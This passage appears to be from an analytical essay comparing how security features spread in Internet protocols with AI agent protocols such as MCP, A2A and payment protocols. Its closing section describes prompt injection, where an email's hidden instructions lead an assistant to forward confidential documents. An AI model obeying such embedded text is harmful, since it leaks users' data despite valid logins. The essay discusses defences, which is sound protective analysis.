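Route certification deals with a different kind of forgery. Internet providers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which addresses they can reach. BGP can't check these announcements, so a provider can claim someone else's addresses, by mistake or on purpose, and receive traffic meant for them. In 2004 Bellovin still considered routing the big exception to the Internet's progress on security. In 2008 Pakistan's main telephone company accidentally took YouTube offline around the world by claiming YouTube's addresses.

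The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), whose main specifications date from 2012, lets the holder of a block of addresses sign a record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that do not match. RPKI has recently reached about 50 per cent coverage. The bodies that hand out addresses let their members create these records at no extra charge, and from about 2019 several very large networks began rejecting announcements that did not match. A company that signed a record then got some protection immediately, even if most small networks never checked it.

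IPv6, the version of IP that engineers eventually chose instead of CLNP, mainly solves the shortage of addresses, but its history shows how slowly even a badly needed change can spread. The IETF published the standard in 1998, and about half of Internet users now have it. A computer with only IPv6 cannot communicate directly with one that has only IPv4, so early adopters had to run both and could reach almost nobody new. Most organisations found that they could put off the change by sharing one IPv4 address among many computers. The networks that moved fastest tended to be those that were adding customers and running out of addresses.

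IPv6 was also a test of whether a security feature can spread as part of something else. Its designers made IPsec mandatory, which Ozment and Schechter gave as an example of bundling. But somebody still had to manage IPsec's keys, so having the software did not mean using it. In 2011 the IETF reduced the requirement to a recommendation. IPv6 continued to spread without the requirement, while IPsec remained common mainly in private networks where one organisation controls both ends.

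The latest figures for the four measure different things, so they give only a rough ranking.

| Retrofit | Standard published | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | At least 95 per cent of page loads in Chrome |
| IPv6 | 1998 | About 50 per cent of users |
| RPKI | 2012 | About 50 per cent coverage |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Below 10 per cent |

### Four conditions for survival

These cases suggest four conditions that help a safety feature survive in a protocol people already use:

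1. The party that pays for the feature also benefits from it.
2. The tools are free and easy to use.
3. The dominant software turns the feature on by default, or penalises people who leave it off.
4. A gatekeeper or a law requires it.

| Feature | Payer benefits? | Free tools? | On by default? | Required? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH | Yes | Yes | On most Unix systems | By many organisations, for their own staff | Nearly universal |
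| HTTPS before 2015 | Shops and banks | No | No | By card companies, for shops | Mostly shops and banks |
| HTTPS since 2018 | Yes, by avoiding warnings | Yes | Yes | By the US government, for its own sites | Nearly universal |
| IPv6 | Networks short of addresses | Yes | On phones and computers | By some governments, for their own networks | About half |
| RPKI | In part | Yes | No | In effect, by large networks that reject false routes | About half |
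| DNSSEC | Very little | Yes | Rarely | By the US government, for its own names | Below a tenth |

A feature does not need all four conditions to spread. SSH would probably have spread without any requirement, because the organisations that installed it benefited. For features that mostly benefit other people, no single condition seems to have been enough. DNSSEC had free tools and a government order, but neither led to wide adoption. Online shops had a strict gatekeeper that required HTTPS, but it had no power to require HTTPS elsewhere.

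The third condition seems the most powerful when the people who must adopt a safety feature have little to gain from it. A few browser makers could alter a label and so change what millions of site owners wanted. They could do this without a vote or a law, but only because most of the world already used their browsers. Concentrated power makes a protocol's leaders hard to hold to account, but it can also make a safety feature much easier to spread if those leaders want it.

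The table has only six rows, and the conditions come from the same cases it uses to illustrate them. The conditions also overlap, since a warning in a dominant browser is both a default and a kind of requirement. They are more useful for spotting features likely to fail than for predicting exactly how far one will spread.

### What the survivors gave up

The security features that spread were often narrower than the ones engineers had wanted. RPKI checks only which network an announcement claims as its origin, so a dishonest network can still pretend to be on the route to that origin. Researchers had proposed more expensive schemes that would check the whole route, but Internet providers had adopted none of them by 2006, and such checks are still rare.

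HTTPS certificates also came to prove less. Ozment and Schechter noted in 2006 that competition had pushed prices down and led issuers to inspect their customers less. A free certificate today proves only that its holder controls a website's name. A fraudster who registers a name that looks like a bank's can get one in minutes, and the browser will show no warning.

HTTPS normally provides confidentiality and integrity, two of the five services on ISO's list. It provides only half of authentication, because it identifies the website but seldom the visitor. Most sites still use passwords to identify visitors, though HTTPS encrypts the passwords in transit. Non-repudiation has done worst, because HTTPS gives neither side a signed record of the exchange to show to anyone else. If a customer and a bank disagree about who ordered a payment, they usually have to rely on the bank's own logs. A better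 record might benefit the customer, but the bank would have to pay for it.

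## Which safety features are surviving in agent protocols

The designers of agent protocols had security tools that Cerf and Kahn lacked. MCP and A2A run over the web, so HTTPS can encrypt their messages. OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password, was more than ten years old when MCP appeared. But the first version of MCP, released in November 2024, had no authentication requirements for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MCP's origins as a way to connect programs on one computer.

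### How an MCP login works

MCP's developers added OAuth in March 2025. Suppose someone wants an assistant to read files in a company's online storage, which has its own MCP server.

1. The assistant's client sends a request without proof of permission. The server refuses it and returns the address of an authorisation server, the system that handles logins.
2. The client registers with the authorisation server, or shows that it is already known there.
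3. The client opens the user's browser. The user logs in and sees what the client wants, such as permission to read files.
4. If the user agrees, the authorisation server sends a one-time code to the client's return address. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client includes the token in every later request. The MCP server has to check that the token is valid and meant for that server.

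If the assistant later tries to change a file, the server can refuse because the token covers only reading. The client can then ask the user for the extra permission. A token therefore does two of the jobs of a safety feature: it ties requests to a user's decision and limits what the assistant can do.

The login rules have changed in every version since the first.

| Version | Main change to logins |
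|---|---|
| November 2024 | No requirements for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth added, with a recommendation that clients be able to register themselves automatically |
| June 2025 | Servers must reject tokens meant for other servers |
| November 2025 | A safer registration method recommended, with the old one kept as a fallback |
| July 2026 | The old method marked for eventual removal, and new checks on who sent a login reply |

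Under the Model Context Protocol, a server's owner can do without a login, but one who wants a login over the web is expected to use OAuth. This seems to be why Zhou and colleagues call OAuth mandatory from March 2025, while Bucknall and colleagues call it optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) and *Authorization* (2026) both label authorisation "OPTIONAL". For servers on the user's own computer, they advise against the OAuth login process and tell developers to take credentials from the computer's settings.

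### Replacing a flawed registration method

Step 2 caused the most trouble. OAuth was designed for developers who register a program by hand with each service it will use. That is impractical when thousands of MCP servers may receive requests from clients that have never connected to them before. MCP first addressed this with Dynamic Client Registration, in which a client sends its name and return address and immediately gets an identifier.

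The method is safe only if the authorisation server checks what it receives. Many servers accept any name and return address from anyone, so an impostor can pose as a well-known assistant and have a user's approval sent to an address the impostor chose. Bucknall and colleagues report that server developers often lacked the expertise to implement the method correctly.

The replacement is the Client ID Metadata Document, a file listing the client's name and permitted return addresses. The file's web address is now the client's identifier, and the authorisation server fetches the file from there. An impostor can't put a file on a real company's website, but can still register a similar-looking domain.

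Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the old registration method as deprecated, meaning that new software should not adopt it. A policy introduced in the same version requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal, so the old method will stay until at least July 2027. A client that dropped it today could not register automatically with services that support only that method.

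The July version handled another weakness more cleverly. Authorisation servers should now include their identity in login replies, so that a client can tell if a reply came from the wrong server. They can also announce in advance that they do this. If a server has, the client must reject a reply without an identity; otherwise it can accept the reply as before.

This avoids Bob's problem with unsigned email, because the client knows when to expect proof. Each server benefits as soon as it adopts the feature, even if other servers haven't. MCP's developers expect to require the identity in a later version.

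### How many servers ask for a login

Zhou and colleagues searched for remote MCP servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index devices and services on the Internet. They found 28,715 candidates and sent each one MCP's opening request; 7,973 replied as working MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that only one was not an MCP server.

| How the server controls access | Servers | Share |
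|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Leaving a server open can be reasonable, since a weather service, for example, may have nothing to protect. Most of the open servers the researchers inspected were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let anyone who connected look up more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

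Wang and colleagues' October 2026 survey of the official registry found that a smaller share of servers required a login. Of the servers that either answered or refused, 32 per cent refused requests made without a login, compared with the 59 per cent that had some form of authentication in Zhou and colleagues' study. The studies used different lists of servers, and some servers may answer an opening request without a login but require one before running a tool. In both studies, a large share of remote servers were open to anyone.

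Zhou and colleagues then tested how well servers implemented OAuth. They started with the 1,118 that advertised automatic registration, because testing the others would have meant registering by hand at each one. After they removed duplicates, servers that needed no login, and servers they could not reach or test, 119 remained. Their software monitored complete logins and sent altered requests to see which the servers would accept, and the researchers confirmed each result by hand.

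All 119 servers had at least one flaw, for a total of 325. Automatic registration was flawed in 96.6 per cent of them, and 85.7 per cent failed to protect clients that run on users' own machines, for example by not showing users where their approval would be sent. The researchers' reports led to nine entries in the public catalogue of security flaws.

The 96.6 per cent figure covers only servers that offered the risky method and that outsiders could test, about one in twenty of those with OAuth. The researchers had to exclude 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and those may well be better protected. They also stopped before reaching any real user's data, so they found missing checks, not evidence of theft. Still, it is a bad sign that none of the 119 teams got everything right.

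Part of the reason may be that OAuth is now a family of standards. MCP's July 2026 login rules draw on ten other specifications, two of them still drafts. A developer who followed the March 2025 version would also have had to revise the work three times in 16 months. Borrowing mature standards meant MCP's developers didn't have to invent their own security, but it did not make security easy for server operators.

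### The dispute over local servers

Local servers need a different kind of protection, because the assistant starts them. The user's settings contain a command for each server, which the assistant passes to the operating system to run. In April 2026 the security company OX Security announced that MCP's official software kits did this without checking the command. Anyone who could alter the settings could therefore make the computer run a program of their choice.

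OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a "critical, systemic vulnerability" and estimates that it affects up to 200,000 servers. The researchers ran commands on six companies' live systems and submitted a test entry to 11 MCP registries, nine of which accepted it. OX sells products that detect the problem, so it had a commercial reason to describe it in the strongest terms, but the tests on live systems are hard to dismiss.

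OX proposed four remedies, which the blog post flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists:

- Start only servers described in a manifest, a file that declares what a server is and how to run it.
- Block high-risk commands by default.
- Make developers switch on a setting marked as dangerous before a program can build these commands as it runs.
- Have registries demand manifests signed by developers whose identity someone has verified.

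Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told OX that the behaviour was "expected". Its position was that MCP trusts the user's settings, so the developer of each application has to keep untrusted text out of them. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* likewise leaves isolation to whoever sets the server up, on the grounds that a malicious local server can already do anything on the computer "by virtue of being run".

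The manifest rule would also have broken every existing local server. Bucknall and colleagues explain that every server author would have had to publish a manifest and every client developer would have had to enforce it, and that such a change becomes harder to organise as more people use MCP.

The best argument for Anthropic's side comes from a software developer who commented on Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. The developer argued that checking the command achieves nothing, because an attacker who controls both the command and the server it starts can put the harmful code in the server instead.

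That is true of a malicious server that a user chooses to install, but less convincing for products that let a web form, or text an AI model has read, change the settings. In those cases the attacker controls only the command, and a list of permitted commands would often have stopped the attack.

Leaving the problem to each developer also meant that only three of the ten affected products OX listed had issued a patch when it published. Four in five applications use the official kits, so a change there could have reached most of them. Of the four remedies, the setting marked as dangerous looks like the best compromise. The kits could have shown a warning for a year before enforcing it, much as MCP now does with deprecated features.

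MCP does have one firm rule here. According to the security firm Cantina, clients that offer one-click installation of local servers must show the exact command, identify it as potentially dangerous and get the user's approval. This protects only people who read and understand the command, and most people who want one-click installation probably won't.

### What MCP requires and what it only advises

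Internet specifications distinguish between what software MUST do and what it SHOULD do, and MCP follows the same convention. A developer can ignore a SHOULD for a good reason and still comply. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) contains these rules:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Check inputs, control access and limit how often clients can call tools | Server | Must |
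| Distrust a server's labels for its own tools, unless the server is trusted | Client | Must |
| Let a person refuse a tool call | Application | Should |
| Ask the user before sensitive operations | Client | Should |
| Show the user what information a tool is about to receive | Client | Should |
| Keep a record of tool use for audits | Client | Should |

In MCP, every rule that gives a person control over the agent is a "SHOULD", meaning it is recommended but not required. An assistant can therefore comply with MCP without ever asking permission or keeping records.

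The specification's introduction uses much stricter language, but without formal force. In Model Context Protocol (2024), the launch version, users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". This "must" is in lower case, and under the convention only capitals create a formal requirement. Compliance would also be impossible to test because it depends on what the user understands, just as compliance with FIPA's rules depends on what agents believe.

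The consent wording has become neither weaker nor more binding. The same sentence appears in Model Context Protocol (2025) and in the July 2026 version, and by late 2025 the developers had added a warning not to trust tool descriptions. The login rules, by contrast, have grown longer and stricter in almost every version. One likely reason is that two programs must agree on how to log in to connect, but they can exchange messages without anyone asking the user for consent.

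The July version retains the advice to keep an audit record, although it deprecates Logging, a feature that let servers send diagnostic messages to clients. Developers can use a general-purpose logging standard instead. The July version also describes how to label a request so that engineers can follow it from one system to the next, which should make it easier to investigate what an agent did.

Akamai, which sells web security services, says removing sessions eliminates the risk of session hijacking but leaves developers to build important protections themselves. For example, a shop's server could previously store a customer's basket as part of the session. Now it gives the assistant a basket number, which the assistant sends back with each request. The server should check every time that the basket belongs to the person making the request. If the shop has no login, anyone who learns the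 number can use the basket.

### Does anyone read the question?

Many coding assistants ask for approval before they run a tool, but let users turn these requests off because there can be too many to review carefully. If an agent makes 200 tool calls in an afternoon and the user spends five seconds on each, approval takes about 17 minutes, and the user has probably stopped reading the requests long before the end.

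Asking less often could therefore give people more control. An assistant might read files freely but ask before it deletes one or sends an email. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the client cannot rely on the label unless it trusts the server. So the company that makes the assistant has to decide when it should ask, and no survey covers enough assistants to show how companies decide this.

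### Screening, signatures and identity

The official MCP registry relies on its users to report bad entries. Its developers have postponed scanning servers' source code and checking for tool descriptions written to manipulate a model. OX's test shows the risk of accepting entries unchecked, but a registry would also have to check each new version to catch servers that become harmful after they are accepted. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that behaved properly for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider.

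In A2A, a company can optionally add a digital signature to its Agent Card, which describes its agent, so that clients can check where the card came from and that nobody has altered it. If a client fetches the card directly from the company's website, HTTPS already gives it much the same assurance. The signature matters more when the card comes from a directory or another agent.

Signing A2A agent cards resembles DNSSEC, which seemed less urgent once most websites had HTTPS. A client also cannot reject unsigned cards until most companies sign theirs. There seems to be no public count of signed cards, but the protocol's design gives little reason to expect many.

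A signed card shows which company published an agent, but companies will also want to know who is responsible for an agent that contacts them. In 2026 Cerf joined the advisory council of Innovation Labs, which is working on this problem. Its design, DNSid, would give each agent a lasting identity tied to an existing domain name and backed by cryptographic proof, according to The Next Web's *A father of the internet wants to give AI agents an identity*. Innovation Labs has submitted the design to the IETF and says it is running trials with several large cloud companies it has not named.

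Using domain names is sensible because companies already have them and software everywhere can look them up. It would also be good business for Identity Digital, which owns Innovation Labs and runs domain-name registries. But like a free website certificate, a domain name proves only who controls the name. Cerf told reporters that he also wants to know what authority an agent has and who gave it, and an identity alone does not establish either.

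Several groups are developing rival standards, and Cerf expects whichever one works to win, as he says happened with TCP/IP. TCP/IP did work, but ARPA also paid for the software and disconnected sites that refused to use it. Companies gain little from registering identities under a standard until many companies use it to check them. A similar problem held DNSSEC back, and DNSid has no agency like ARPA to fund and enforce its adoption.

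### Permission to pay

An agent's authority matters most immediately in payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed documents called mandates. A customer who is present signs the final basket, while one who will be away signs limits in advance, such as a train to Leeds on Tuesday for no more than £200. The shop and the payment company can check the signature before any money moves.

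The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, is simpler. The agent passes the shop a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The agent never receives the customer's card details.

A mandate provides a signed record of an order, which HTTPS does not. Such records have rarely been widely adopted, but payments could be an exception because shops, banks and card companies lose money to fraud. Card companies can also refuse transactions that lack proof, just as they once required online shops to use HTTPS.

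Success in payments might not carry over to other uses of agents, just as the card companies' rule did little to spread HTTPS beyond online shops. A hospital's agent also needs permission to change an appointment, but no card company is involved to enforce that requirement.

### The features scored

The table applies the four conditions from the record of Internet security to each feature.

| Feature | Payer benefits? | Free, easy tools? | On by default? | Required? | Prediction | Result so far |
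|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login for remote servers | If the data is private | Free, not easy | No | No | Common for private data only | 32 to 59 per cent of servers |
| Safer client registration | In part | Free | Preferred, but the old method still works | No | Slow | 46 per cent of OAuth servers advertised the old method in the 2026 study |
| Limits on starting local servers | Very little | No | No | Only for one-click installation | Weak | Official kits unchanged after OX's report |
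| Human approval of tool calls | In part, but it costs time | Yes | In many assistants | By EU law, for high-risk systems | Lasts for rare, risky actions | Not measured |
| Records of tool use | Companies, yes | Yes | Varies | By EU law, for high-risk systems | Common inside companies | Not measured |
| Registry screening | Very little | In part | No | No | Weak | 9 of 11 registries accepted OX's test entry |
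| Signed Agent Cards | Very little | Yes | No | No | Rare | Not measured |
| Permission to pay | Yes | Yes | In shopping protocols | By payment companies | Widespread in payments | Too early |
| Agent identity | Little until others check it | Not yet | No | No | Slow | Trials |

The predictions fit the three rows that have numbers, but this is weak support because the numbers were already public when the conditions were applied, and several of the scores are matters of judgement. Registration will be a fairer test. If the conditions are correct, many servers will still offer the old registration method in July 2027 unless the main assistants start refusing it or warning users about it.

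Bucknall and colleagues claim only that the conditions exist for MCP to develop a security deficit like the early Internet's. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that such a deficit has begun to build up, at least in logins. MCP's developers replaced the flawed registration method within eight months of introducing it, which is very fast by the standards of DNSSEC or IPv6, but the old method survived because people were already using it.

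### Can a few companies change the defaults?

Bucknall and colleagues suggest copying what worked for HTTPS: free tools that scan and certify servers, warnings when an agent connects to an uncertified one, and rules that make large buyers and governments insist on certification. The warnings are probably the most promising, because a few companies make the assistants that most people use. Each company can update its assistant for everyone in days, without the owners of thousands of servers having to do anything.

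A simple extension of the earlier formula shows how many companies would have to act. Suppose that fixing a server costs its owner 3 more than the owner gains from the fix. If every assistant showed a warning, the owner would lose 5 in departing users. If assistants with a share s of the users show it, the owner loses 5s, and fixes the server when

5s ≥ 3

so s has to be at least 0.6. If three assistants each have 30 per cent of the users, one acting alone achieves nothing, but two acting together are enough. The numbers are invented, but some such threshold probably exists, and it is much easier for two or three companies to reach it than for thousands of server owners to agree.

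Companies that make AI assistants may not want to enforce safety features the way browser makers did. A browser maker risked little by labelling a website insecure, because the site's owner got the blame. An assistant that keeps interrupting its users, or refuses to connect to a server they want, may lose them to a rival that does not. Companies therefore have an incentive to make agents ask fewer questions, and their control over defaults would let them remove a safety feature as quickly as they could add one. MCP's rules would let them drop human approval, which is a recommendation (a "SHOULD") and not a requirement.

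### When the message itself is the attack

Suppose an assistant with permission to read and send email is summarising someone's inbox, and one message contains instructions for the assistant to forward confidential documents. The assistant may obey. Every check in the protocol still succeeds, because the user has logged in, the token is valid and the server is genuine.

This weakness, known as prompt injection, arises because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as the same kind of text. Developers can tell the model to ignore orders in emails, but other text can persuade it to disregard that instruction. A long conversation can also push early safety instructions out of the text the model can consider. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) concludes that instructions to the model are not enough and that something outside the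 model has to check what it does.

Networks in the 1980s had no problem quite like this. A router could forward a forged datagram, but text inside the datagram could not change the router's task. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to phishing, in which criminals deceive a person rather than a machine. They think logins and verification will remain essential but will not be sufficient.

Protocols can still reduce the damage. If the assistant's token allows it to read email but not send it, the hidden paragraph cannot make it forward anything through that server. If sending requires approval, the user has a chance to notice a strange recipient, and an audit record would show afterwards what had happened. Narrow permissions and human approval are more valuable because models are vulnerable to prompt injection, but MCP makes narrow permissions optional and only recommends human approval.

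Better models could also help, and deploying them would avoid the problem that slowed every retrofit to the Internet. A company can replace the model behind its assistant for all its users at once, without server owners having to change anything. But Bucknall and colleagues point out that frequent updates also make the remaining risk harder to predict. A server owner who has tested which requests an assistant refuses may find that the next model behaves differently.
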